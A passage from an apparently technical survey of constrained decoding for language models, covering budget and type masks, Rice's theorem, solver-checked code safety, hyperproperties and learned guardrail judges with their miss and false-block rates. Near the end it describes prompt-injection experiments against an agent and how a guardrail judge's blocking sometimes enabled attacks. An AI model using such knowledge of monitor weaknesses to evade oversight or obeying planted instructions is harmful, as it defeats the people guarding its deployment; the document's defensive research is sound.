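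The budget rule intervenes as late as it can. In the worked example, a model that would otherwise write 1555 has produced `{"x":155` when the mask allows only the closing brace. The output is a valid object with a number about ten times too small. Truncation would have left invalid text and a stop code that indicated the cutoff to the caller. With the budget rule, the run ends normally, so the caller gets no such warning.

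The TruncProof results show the same exchange on a larger scale. With greedy decoding on Gemma2-2B, Outlines produced 36 valid outputs in 100 tasks, and 22 of them matched the reference. TruncProof produced 100 valid outputs, but only 21 matched. A parser would have caught the 64 invalid outputs from Outlines, but it would accept all 79 TruncProof outputs that didn't match. Some of those 79 may still be usable, since an exact match is a strict test.

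Search improves the content because it compares whole endings. Tree search, for example, tries continuations to the end before it commits to each token, and favours beginnings that lead to text to which the model assigns a high probability. Kato and Tarashima found that search helps only if the mask takes the token budget into account. Under SynCode, the model assigned truncated outputs a higher probability than the reference answers, so a search for probable text favours them. Under TruncProof, the model assigned outputs that had to close early a lower probability than the reference answers, so search steers away from them. Accordingly, beam search raised TruncProof's exact matches from 21% to 37%, but lowered the share of valid Outlines outputs from 36% to 4%. Tree search was 11 to 20 times slower than greedy decoding.

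The SQL tests in *Stay Within Your Bounds* show how much damage forced tokens can do. The table gives the share of queries that returned the right result when SWYB's score adjustments were switched off.

| Model | No mask | SWYB, one candidate | SWYB, four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3% | 26.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.8% | 22.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4% | 22.2% | 61.6% |

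With one candidate, every query was valid SQL, but far fewer were correct than with no mask. According to the paper, this version falls back on a token from the automaton whenever the model's proposal breaks the grammar. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from how SWYB selects candidates. A mask over the whole vocabulary would instead fall back on the model's next-best allowed token.

Dang and colleagues found that such a mask had little effect on SQL accuracy. With a single draft, 59.0% of queries were correct under the budget mask and 59.8% under the ordinary one. With eight drafts, the budget mask did better, at 69.0% compared with 67.2%. They also tested a version that estimates the probability of an acceptable ending, which approximates true conditioning on *L*. It reached 67.9% with four drafts, compared with 65.4% for the ordinary mask, but only 56.2% with a single draft.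 In the tool-calling tests, this version took 5 to 17 milliseconds per token.

A budget mask alone does not change the model's own probabilities. In the earlier bracket example, a third of masked runs never finish because the model opens brackets with probability 0.6 and closes them with probability 0.4. With a budget of 100 tokens, all runs finish, but in those that would have gone on forever, the nesting depth still grows by about 0.2 per token. After around 83 tokens, about 17 brackets are open and 17 tokens remain, so the rest of the output is closing brackets.

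Developers can reduce such endings by removing optional whitespace from the grammar, which leaves more of the budget for content, or by setting a budget well above the expected length. They can also record when the budget changes the output. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* proves that greedy decoding gives the same tokens with and without a mask up to the first token that the mask rejects. By the same reasoning, greedy decoding gives the same tokens with a budget mask as with an ordinary mask until the budget first blocks the model's choice. If the decoder reports that position, the caller knows where the budget began to affect a valid output.

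## How far masks reach into the meaning of programs

A budget mask can guarantee a complete program that follows the grammar, but the program may still divide by zero or compute the wrong result. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, is a general obstacle to enforcing requirements on what a program does when it runs. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not.

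No algorithm can decide, for example, whether a program returns the square of its input. For any program `p` that needs no input, we can write a new program that runs `p`, ignores the result and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if `p` halts and never returns anything if `p` runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether a program computes squares could therefore also decide whether `p` halts, which Turing proved impossible.

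This is worse for a decoder than the earlier example of a program with a record of its run, where software could check finished outputs. If the requirement is "the program squares its input", the decoder cannot determine when to allow the end token. Storing the output and testing it before delivery does not help either.

The theorem applies only to exact answers for arbitrary programs, so we can avoid its limits either by restricting the language until the property becomes decidable or by replacing *L* with a smaller set *L′* whose members software can recognise. If every member of *L′* is in *L*, a mask for *L′* guarantees membership of *L*, but it also excludes the good programs outside *L′*. We call this second method *conservative approximation* because it rejects every program that it cannot show to be good.

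Type systems are the most familiar example. A type describes a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, and a type checker tests whether each operation receives the kind it needs. Suppose a function must return a number but contains a branch that returns text if the square of a whole number is negative. That branch never runs, so the function never returns text, but a typical type checker still rejects it. Rice's theorem does not rule out a type checker that always gives an answer, because being well typed is a property of the program's text.

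### Restricting the language

The game-script language in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, in which every script halts, takes the first way. Many other small languages serve a single purpose, such as the one for questions about pictures of coloured shapes in *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026). The question "What color is the cube?" becomes a chain of four steps: take all objects, keep the cubes, check that there is exactly one, and return its colour. Each step must receive the kind of input it needs, and the steps must not form a cycle. Without cycles, every program halts, and software can check the inputs by following the chain.

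Their decoder applies an ordinary grammar mask to each token. Whenever the model completes a step or a connection, a solver checks whether the unfinished program can still be completed in a way that obeys all the rules. If it cannot, the decoder returns to the last point that passed the check and tries again. Across four such languages and six models, this method produced on average 23% more outputs that obeyed the rules than decoding without a mask, and 8% more than using the grammar mask alone.

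### Type-constrained decoding

General-purpose languages allow arbitrary loops, so masks for them usually rely on stricter conditions. Mündler and colleagues built a mask for TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript. In their tests, 94% of the compilation errors in generated programs were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so a grammar mask would not prevent most of them.

Their automaton reads the program character by character. Its states record the declared variables and their types, the current function's return type and the type required at the current position. It creates these states as it reads, because no finite set prepared in advance would cover every program. The construction leaves no dead states, which Mündler and colleagues call the *prefix property*. Therefore, if the automaton still has a state after reading a partial program, that program can be completed into a well-typed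 one.

Half-written expressions are the hard part. Suppose `num` is a number and the text so far ends in `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` needs a string as its first argument.

| Continuation | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | no | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | no | No variable is called `number` |
| `()` | no | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | no | The argument would be a number |
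| `.toString()` | yes | It turns the number into text |

Without the type mask, CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. A checker that rejected `num` for having the wrong type would also have blocked the good continuation.

To find such continuations, the software searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose arrows are operations. From "number", the arrow `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". The decoder can always write out a path the search finds, because it can fill any missing arguments with fixed values such as `0`. In a function body, the mask blocks the closing brace until every path through the function returns a value of the declared type. The decoder can always meet this requirement, because a fixed value of that type is always available.

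The graph is infinite, because functions can return functions that return functions, and so on. The search therefore skips most types that are more complex than both its start and its goal. If it finds no path, the mask blocks the token, even though a path may exist. A finished program is always well typed, but the model cannot write some well-typed programs. Mündler and colleagues prove this for a small core language and extend the method to a large part of TypeScript.

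The tests covered six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Constrained decoding reduced the number of programs that failed to compile from 292 to 94 out of 3,816 on HumanEval and from 248 to 117 out of 2,304 on MBPP. The remaining failures included runs that never finished. Generation took about 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP. To save time, the decoder checks only the token it has drawn and draws again if the check fails. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step exceeded the five-minute limit on every task.

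Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass the task's tests, rose much less. The average relative gain for programs written from scratch was 3.5%. For example, Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The gain was 37% when the task was to repair a program that did not compile, since those programs all started out failing.

### What rejecting good programs costs

To get these results, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the mask and generated a new one under the mask only when the first had failed. They did this to imitate a type checker for all of TypeScript, because theirs covered only part of the language. The results therefore leave out the main drawback of conservative approximation, which is that the mask can spoil a program that would have compiled without it.

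*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) used the same mask in every constrained run. Programs generated without the mask passed the tests significantly more often in 22 of 24 comparisons. The table shows results for three of the models on HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Compiles: no mask / mask | Passes tests: no mask / mask | Unfinished under mask |
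|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 35.7% / 32.0% | 6.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% / 94.9% | 50.3% / 46.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% / 90.9% | 82.3% / 72.3% | 3.5% |

A run counted as unfinished after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Apart from unfinished runs, only 0.69% of masked outputs were invalid, so the guarantee for finished programs almost always held.

The mask does harm by excluding good programs. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without a mask. The type checker behind the mask rejected 982 of them, or 23%. Many of these rejections occurred because the checker doesn't support some ordinary features, such as calling a function before its definition, and not because of the limits of the type search.

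In one task, the model had to count even and odd palindromes. Without the mask, it called `isPalindrome` and defined that function further down, which TypeScript allows. With the mask, the model wrote `is`, and the checker then blocked the rest of the name because the function was not yet defined. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then began to define a helper function that nothing calls. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution started a loop that lasted until the limit.

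A restriction can greatly reduce accuracy even if it excludes no content. Biagiola and colleagues also had models write configuration files in TOML, where `a=1` and `a = 1` mean the same. With a mask for the full grammar, Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, matched the reference file exactly in 62.5% of runs. Forbidding the space before the equals sign lowered the share to 1.9%. Forbidding comments made no difference. The effect depends more on how often the model would have used the excluded form than on how much of the language the mask excludes.

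Together, the two studies suggest generating without the type mask first, running the real compiler, and using the mask only for a second attempt if compilation fails. Masks also help less as models improve. Without a mask, the 80-billion-parameter model made syntax errors in only 0.2% of its finished TOML files, and the full grammar mask did not improve its results.

### Sets of programs

Mündler and colleagues' automaton handles only types, whereas *ChopChop* provides a general method that lets developers supply their own requirements. It treats a partial text as the set of all programs it could still become, called its *program space*, and checks whether that set contains an acceptable program. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, call this problem *realizability*.

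The program space is usually infinite, so the software needs a finite description of it. One example is the set *S* of all sums of whole numbers. An inductive construction starts with the single numbers, then includes the sums of two numbers, then the sums of three, and never finishes. *Coinduction* describes the set by how its members unfold. A member of *S* is either a number or a member of *S* followed by a plus sign and a number. This description refers to itself, so a computer can store it as a small graph with an arrow back to the start. The same method works for any infinite structure with only finitely many different parts, called a *regular* structure.

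A developer writes a requirement as a *pruner*, a function that removes unacceptable programs from a space. When the pruner reaches a part it has already handled, ChopChop inserts an arrow to the earlier result. This lets the pruner process an infinite space in finitely many steps, as long as the result is regular too. ChopChop then checks whether any program is left, using the same kind of marking that finds useless symbols in a grammar.

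In the earlier example of odd integers with an even total, the second number in the text `1+2` could be 2 or a longer number that starts with 2. The first pruner removes 2 and keeps the longer numbers that end in an odd digit. The second keeps even totals by pairing odd numbers with odd and even with even. Both pruners keep `1+21`, so `1+2` is completable.

In the first realistic test, models had to rewrite a small program without changing what it computes, for instance by giving a name to part of a formula. In a full programming language, Rice's theorem rules out an exact check for this. ChopChop accepts only programs that it can reach from the original through a fixed list of rewrite rules, such as replacing *x* + *y* by *y* + *x*, applied up to a set limit. It stores the results in an *e-graph*, which groups equal expressions so that many programs can share their parts. If the rules are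 correct, a finished output is guaranteed to be equivalent to the original. However, the mask also blocks equivalent programs when the rules cannot establish the equivalence. Such programs seem to have been rare here. A manual check of 600 programs from runs without this mask found only 8 that could be called equivalent although the rules did not prove it.

The second test was type safety for a part of TypeScript. The set of well-typed programs is not regular, so no pruner can isolate it exactly. ChopChop's pruner errs in the opposite direction from Mündler and colleagues' search, keeping every well-typed program in its part of the language and also some ill-typed ones. For example, it does not prune the argument of a function call until the function is known. The decoder can therefore reach a dead end, but a check of the finished program still rejects ill-typed outputs.

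The tests used three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures. The table shows the number of successful runs. A TypeScript run counted as successful if the program compiled.

| Task | Runs | No mask | Grammar mask | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent program, answer only | 150 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| Equivalent program, code between markers | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 |
| Type-safe TypeScript | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 |

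In the first row, models often added explanations to the code. The grammar mask did not prevent this, because a function call in the small language is a sequence of words. A sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version" therefore counted as a valid program. The equivalence mask blocks such a sentence because the words in it are undefined variables.

In the third row, the grammar mask did worse than no mask because its grammar covered only part of TypeScript and excluded programs that would have compiled. Mündler and colleagues' decoder, which supports more of the language, succeeded in 1,035 of the 1,080 runs. ChopChop added 64 to 204 milliseconds per token on the TypeScript tasks, and the largest of the three models takes about 81 milliseconds per token without ChopChop.

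A type mask can also act too late. In one run with only the grammar mask, the model declared a variable as constant and wrote code to change it seven lines later. ChopChop would block the change, but by then the model would already have written the declaration and planned its loop around it. In such cases the model usually fails to recover and fills the rest of the program with useless code.

### Solver-checked safety in C

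Program spaces are a poor fit for requirements that depend on the values of variables, since each possible value would need its own part of the graph. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, pass such requirements to a logic solver. They target three faults in C programs: using a null pointer (a memory address that points to nothing), dividing by zero, and reading a variable before it has a value. This partial program contains two of them:

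`void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

The call to `malloc` returns a null pointer if it cannot get memory, and `num` could be zero. No later line can repair either fault, so the text is a bad prefix. A model may write the same statement if it first checks both values.

The system, AGDecode, starts from an *attribute grammar*, whose rules also define how to compute facts about the program, such as the value of an expression. It represents the unwritten parts of the program as holes and translates the partial program into logical implications. The solver then looks for a way to fill the holes so that no execution reaches a fault. In one test program, the line `assert(arr)` stops execution if the pointer `arr` is null, so the mask later allowed `arr[`. When Maghera and colleagues removed that line, the mask blocked the bracket.

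They prove that the method allows exactly the right tokens if the solver is ideal, meaning it always returns a correct yes or no. They also checked the core of the theory with a proof assistant. But no ideal solver exists for arbitrary programs, because it would solve the halting problem. A program that runs `p` and then divides by zero is safe exactly when `p` never halts. Real solvers sometimes return "unknown" or run out of time, and AGDecode can handle this in two ways.

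In *conservative mode*, the decoder rejects the token. Every finished program is free of the three faults, but the decoder may exclude safe programs, and it cannot continue if the solver fails on every possible next token. In *speculative mode*, the decoder accepts the token and relies on a later check, which covers the whole text again. A finished program is certain to be safe only if the last check succeeded. If a later check finds a fault, the decoder would have to go back, which the prototype cannot do.

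Maghera and colleagues ran their experiments in speculative mode, with CodeLlama 13B on 77 tasks and a five-second limit per check. Of 11,804 checks, 23% timed out. The median rejection took one or two milliseconds, and the median acceptance took between 1.1 and 2 seconds, depending on the temperature. At that speed, a program of a few hundred tokens takes several minutes.

The difficulty of a check depends less on the program's length than on where the text breaks off. After `arr[i`, the index could become `i`, `i + 1`, `i * 2` or a longer name that begins with `i`, and the solver has to consider all of them. Once the statement is complete, only one reading remains and the check is often quick. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the ends of statements and backtracking if a check fails, much as Agent-C does with complete tool calls.

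The guarantee is also narrow. It doesn't cover reading past the end of an array, for example, because the system has no full model of the computer's memory.

### Well typed and correct

The type mask improved compilation far more than correctness because a well-typed program can still compute the wrong result. In one of Mündler and colleagues' examples, a function had to find the largest divisor of a number. The model wrote a correct loop but no return statement after it, so for some inputs the function would have returned nothing. The mask blocked the closing brace, and the model added `return 1;`. That was a sensible choice, but the mask would also have allowed `return 7;`. Correctness therefore depended on the models. Among the programs that compiled only because of the mask, 17 of 26 from Gemma 2 27B and 15 of 21 from Qwen2.5 32B also passed their tests.

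Training a model to satisfy the type checker can even make its programs less likely to be correct. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Gemma 2 2B for every program that the checker accepted. Without a mask, the share of its HumanEval programs that compiled then rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share that passed the tests fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. Programs in the picture-question language could also obey the rules and still be wrong. With the decoder from *Projectional Decoding* (2026), at least 73% of programs obeyed all the rules for each of three models, but at most 40% gave the right answer.

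The equivalence mask is an exception because the user's request is a formal requirement. When a model had to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale` under a grammar mask, it left out the final `+ start`. The equivalence mask would not have let the program end there. But the equivalence mask works only because the user already has a program that computes the right result.

Most users have at best a few tests. Whether a finished program passes given tests within a time limit is decidable, because software can run it. As a requirement for a mask, passing the tests resembles the rule that a text must contain "refund", because most partial programs can still be completed into one that passes, for example by listing the expected answer for each test input. The mask would therefore block little except the end token, and it would accept a program that only lists those answers.

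## Requirements on truth, harm and other content

The requirement that a program return the square of its input is exact, but no algorithm can recognise every program that meets it. Users of language models also want answers that are true, harm nobody, treat people equally and keep secrets. Masks cannot reliably enforce these requirements either. The reasons vary, and in several cases the form of the requirement is not the problem.

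### False statements as bad prefixes

The rule "never state a falsehood" is a safety property, because every text that violates it has a bad prefix. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The text up to that full stop is a bad prefix, because the model has already stated a falsehood and can't undo the violation by correcting itself in the next sentence.

A perfect judge would be a program that always reports correctly whether a partial text can be continued without stating a falsehood. A decoder could use it to apply the completability rule, and no finished output would then contain a falsehood. The judge would accept "The capital of Australia is Sydney" without a full stop, because the sentence could continue with "according to a common mistake". At that point the mask would block the full stop and the end token but allow many other tokens, much as a ban on the whole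 word "cat" still allows "category".

Ray's Theorem 1, on the rules that a gate for AI agents can enforce, assumes that all checks return correct answers. Ray gives three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. It must keep the total paid to each recipient per day under a cap, send nothing after the user revokes access, and never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. All three are safety properties. Software can add up payments and record that the user has revoked access, but only a fallible judge can tell whether an email contains personal data, so the third rule does not meet the theorem's assumption.

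### What the text alone does not settle

A requirement *L* is a fixed set of texts, so a given text is either always acceptable or never acceptable. But whether a text is true can depend on the circumstances. "The museum is open today" may be true on Tuesday and false on Monday. To enforce truth, we would need a separate requirement $L_c$ for each set of circumstances $c$, and the decoder would have to know which circumstances apply.

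A calendar is enough to settle the museum example, but for many other claims it is hard to say which circumstances matter. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveys 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking. One of its examples is the claim that unemployment is falling. To check this claim, we have to know which period it covers and which revision of the statistics to use. The survey reports that no accepted formalism exists for the period such a claim covers.

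Some systems look up a claim in a database of facts and treat it as false if they find no support, but the database may be incomplete. A decoder could instead enforce the rule "state only what this database supports". Software can check this for simple claims, but the rule blocks true statements missing from the database and allows any errors it contains.

A true statement can also mislead, because readers infer more than the text states. An airline that flew no planes last month could truthfully write that none of its flights crashed. Kekatos and colleagues treat this as a limit of formal truth checks.

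Whether a text causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do with it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a program that checks a model's answers for harmful content. It notes that a nurse may need to know about overdose thresholds, and that a security engineer may need to understand a software flaw to repair it. Harmful and harmless answers can share a topic and vocabulary but differ in their purpose and in how specific and usable their instructions are. The decoder often cannot determine from the question and answer who is asking or why.

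### Words and patterns in place of meanings

Even if everyone agreed on which meaning to ban, a mask would need to recognise it in every wording. The party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words, offers a harmless test. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play it with 194 Italian cards. When Gemma 3 4B was not given the forbidden words, 34.0% of its descriptions followed the rules. Listing the words in the prompt raised this to 91.2%, and masking them and related forms raised it to 98.5%. Nearly all the remaining failures used the target word itself, which the mask did not block.

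In Taboo, human players guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions when the decoder blocked forbidden words, compared with 23% when the models only had instructions. These percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so the difference may be due to chance. But blocking the words did not hide the target. Players are supposed to guess the target in Taboo, but a ban on a topic would fail if readers could still identify the topic.

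The mask also blocked words unrelated to the ban. One card forbade the exclamation *per la miseria*, and the software treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems. This blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and words such as *larghezza* ("width").

Patterns have the same two weaknesses. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes a decoder that searches recent text for the beginnings of email addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers, and masks the tokens that would extend them. The paper describes the result as "provable privacy guarantees". A finite automaton can recognise such patterns, so an exact mask can guarantee that no output contains one, but this does not establish that the output protects anyone's privacy.

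| Output | Matches a pattern? | Reveals personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's private email address | Yes | Yes |
| A shop's published contact address | Yes | No |
| The software version 10.2.0.1 | Yes, as an IP address | No |
| "The village's only dentist has diabetes" | No | Yes |

In tests on synthetic data, the paper reports a substantial reduction in leaks. This result is better evidence about privacy than the guarantee is, because it measures an effect on the data that people want to protect. Frost is more careful about this distinction when describing the streaming filter with pairs of patterns, and states that the filter's exactness is not evidence of semantic safety.

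### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements cannot be enforced by judging one run at a time, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and two applicants whose forms differ only in the name must get the same decision. A trace must then include the prompt as well as the output. If the model approves Anna's application and rejects Omar's otherwise identical one, it violates the requirement, but no judge could detect the violation from either run alone.

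No trace property can express this rule. A model that approves both applicants satisfies it, and so does a model that rejects both. A set of permitted traces that allows both models must contain all four traces, so it also allows a model that breaks the rule by approving Anna and rejecting Omar.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduce the term *hyperproperty* for requirements on a whole system. They represent a system as the set $T$ of all the traces it can produce. A trace property $P$ is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty $H$ is a set of sets of traces:

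$$T \text{ satisfies } P \iff T \subseteq P, \qquad T \text{ satisfies } H \iff T \in H$$

We can check a trace property one trace at a time, but to check a hyperproperty we have to look at the whole set of traces. One example of a hyperproperty is the rule that the average response time over all runs must stay below one second. A single slow run does not violate this rule if enough other runs are fast.

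Another example is *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. For a language model, this means that the output must not depend on a secret in the prompt. We cannot tell from a single output whether this holds, because we would have to know what the model could have written if the secret had been different. We also have to compare runs to check consistency, in the sense of always giving the same answer to the same question.

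A mask can break a hyperproperty that the model satisfies without it. This can't happen with a trace property, because masking only removes traces, and if all of a model's traces satisfy the property, the remaining ones do too. In Clarkson and Schneider's example of a hyperproperty, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they don't reveal it. If we remove the first two choices, the system always outputs the secret.

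A mask that perfectly blocks false statements could disclose confidential information. Suppose a model answers questions about a confidential file with "yes" or "no" at random, so its answers reveal nothing about the file. If a mask blocks the false answer and the model has no way to decline, the model can only give the true answer, which discloses the file's content.

A decoder that remembers earlier runs can enforce some hyperproperties. If it stores every loan decision, all the runs together form one long trace, and "decide as before on an identical application" becomes a safety property of that trace. When an identical application arrives, the mask allows only the stored decision. This works if software can compare the applications field by field. For free-text questions, the decoder also has to recognise when two wordings mean the same thing, and Kekatos and colleagues found no stated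 criterion for when two differently worded claims match.

Designers can also enforce a stricter rule on single runs. For example, if the mask allows approval exactly when the applicant's income is above a fixed amount, the applicant's name cannot affect the decision. The strictest way to protect secrets is to leave them out of the prompt.

### Eventually answering the question

The requirement that the model eventually answer the question combines a safety part with a liveness part, like the rule that an answer must name a source, but it also depends on the meaning of the text. Even with a perfect test for whether the text answers the question, a mask could only withhold the end token until the model had answered, so the model could generate text indefinitely without answering.

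A deadline solved this problem for the required word "refund", because the mask could force the model to spell the word. The decoder cannot force an answer to a question in the same way unless it already has one. A budget mask would also require the length in tokens of the shortest answer, which a judge that only recognises answers does not directly provide. Developers can supply a fixed ending such as "I don't know", which the decoder can always write in time, but then the output is no longer guaranteed to answer the question.

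### Learned judges

In practice, developers replace the perfect judge with a *learned judge*, a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a *stream guardrail* as a judge that labels each new token safe or unsafe, based on the user's question and the text so far. The system stops generation at the first unsafe token.

Let $\hat L$ be the set of texts in which the judge flags no prefix. This set is prefix-closed, because every beginning of an unflagged text is itself unflagged. Software can therefore enforce it exactly by stopping before it releases the first token that would make the judge flag the text, so the delivered text is provably in $\hat L$. But this proof covers only the judge's verdicts. We can only use measured error rates to estimate how closely $\hat L$ matches the set of texts that are actually true or harmless.

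These judges also do not apply the completability rule. According to Lenin and colleagues, the opening of a sentence about making a chemical compound may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. An ideal mask would allow the opening because at least one acceptable continuation exists. A learned judge instead estimates whether the text is already unsafe, so it may stop an answer that would have remained harmless or react only after the reader has seen harmful content.

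Lenin and colleagues' program stops an answer if the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. The judge in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label for potentially controversial text. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that judging single tokens gives unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. Its system judges whole sentences and delays the display by one sentence.

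A judge can also learn to detect the wrong thing. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the judge could score well using the question alone. To test this, they gave it pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same question, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

They then trained it on 106,043 further answers designed around its errors and averaged the old and new versions. Its average F1 score on six English test collections rose from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that the program flags. A program would score about 83.6 if, for example, it missed about one in six unsafe answers and about one in six of its alarms were false. The company that released the program ran these tests.

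### Misses and false blocks

A judge makes a *miss* when it lets a violation through and a *false block* when it stops something that obeys the rule. Ray's Theorem 2 states how far any system can reduce both. Let $I$ be the information available before the decision, and let $\beta$ be the highest miss rate we accept. Among all rules that use only $I$, including rules that decide partly at random, the lowest possible false-block rate is

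$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta)$$

No other rule or combination of judges that uses the same information can do better. The theorem applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics that also identifies the best rule. That rule first blocks the evidence with the highest ratio of frequency among violations to frequency among compliant cases.

For example, suppose a judge gives each text a high, medium or low score.

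| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Medium | 25% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The best rules block high scores first, then medium ones, then low ones.

| Rule | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Block high scores | 30% | 2% |
| Block high and medium scores | 5% | 20% |
| Also block 80% of low scores at random | 1% | 84% |
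| Block everything | 0% | 100% |

If only this score is available, no rule can keep misses to 5% with fewer than 20% false blocks. Among 10,000 texts with 100 violations, the second rule would stop 95 of the 100 violations but also 1,980 compliant texts. Better information can improve these figures. For the rule about personal data, knowing whether the recipient already has the data might help.

Retrying after a rejection also gives a fallible judge another chance to miss a violation, whereas an exact mask rules out violations on every attempt. Suppose that 90% of a model's drafts for a hard question are false, and that the judge misses 5% of false drafts and blocks 10% of true ones. If the decoder makes one attempt, the user gets a false answer in 4.5% of cases, a true one in 9%, and otherwise nothing. If it keeps drawing independent drafts until one passes, the user gets a false answer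 in a third of cases.

### Setting a threshold

Many judges return a number, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. *Conformal calibration* chooses it from examples of known violations. To keep the miss rate at or below a target $\delta$, the developer sorts the judge's scores for $n$ violations and blocks everything that scores at least as high as the $k$-th lowest, where

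$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$$

With 39 examples and a target of 10%, $k$ is 4. If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the sorted list. It therefore falls below the fourth-lowest score with probability at most 4/40, or 10%. If $k$ is 0, the rule blocks everything.

This guarantee holds however good the judge is, because a bad judge only leads to more false blocks. However, it holds only on average over possible sets of examples, and it may not hold if later violations differ from the examples.

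Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short task descriptions, of which 35 counted as violations. He used half of the data to set the threshold and half to test it. At a target of 5%, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 judges. With only 17 or 18 violations for calibration, $k$ was 0, so the procedure would have blocked everything even with a perfect judge. A 5% target needs at least 19 violations for calibration, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

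At a target of 10%, the system with Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items. At the same target on a separate set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 3 billion parameters missed 6.9% of violations and blocked 58% of compliant calls, while one with 7 billion missed 6.4% and blocked 3%.

Small miss rates add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes $H$ actions, each of which independently violates the rule with probability $q$. The probability that at least one violation gets through is

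$$1-(1-q\beta)^H$$

With $q = 10\%$, $\beta = 5\%$ and 20 actions, this is about 9.5%.

Blocking can also change what an agent does next, an effect that neither this formula nor Theorem 2 includes. Ray ran an agent 949 times on tasks where outside text contained planted instructions. A judge with 3 billion parameters reduced the runs in which the agent carried out those instructions from 45 to 4. But it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a repeat with 389 pairs of runs, five attacks succeeded only when the judge was active, because a blocked call had led the agent to act differently. Developers therefore have to test the judge and the agent together.

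### Is filtering by meaning undecidable?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably enforce rules about meaning. A provider may want to block programs written by a language model if they behave harmfully. Whether a program is harmful in this sense depends on what it does, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it correctly for every program.

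Glukhov and colleagues add that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because their inputs, outputs and memories are finite, but that checking how programs behave is still difficult in practice, as experience with malware detection shows. Their argument does not rule out conservative approximation, which catches every violation but also blocks some acceptable outputs. The argument also covers only outputs that describe programs or similar instructions. Undecidability does not explain why a filter may fail to check whether the museum is open, since the filter may just lack the current date.

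In narrow domains, developers can sometimes build a judge that rarely errs. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which compares claims about company finances with filed accounts and passes the comparison to a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. If the 600 claims were a random sample, VeriFin's true miss rate is probably below 0.5%. The weak point of such systems is translating sentences into formulas. The solver's proof applies to the formula, so a wrong claim can receive a valid proof if it is mistranslated.

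A system can also make a less specific claim, which is less informative but more likely to be true. Kekatos and colleagues mention a conformal method that selects the most specific version of a claim that still has a statistical guarantee of correctness. For example, if the evidence does not support "The bridge opened in May 1932", the system might write "in 1932" or "in the 1930s" instead.

Some services need only a fixed set of answers. Glukhov and colleagues note that a provider can restrict outputs to a set approved in advance, though this makes the model less useful. *L* is then finite, so an ideal mask enforces it and every run stops. People can check each answer for truth and harm beforehand, but someone has to update the set when the facts change. The model can still give an answer that does not fit the question.

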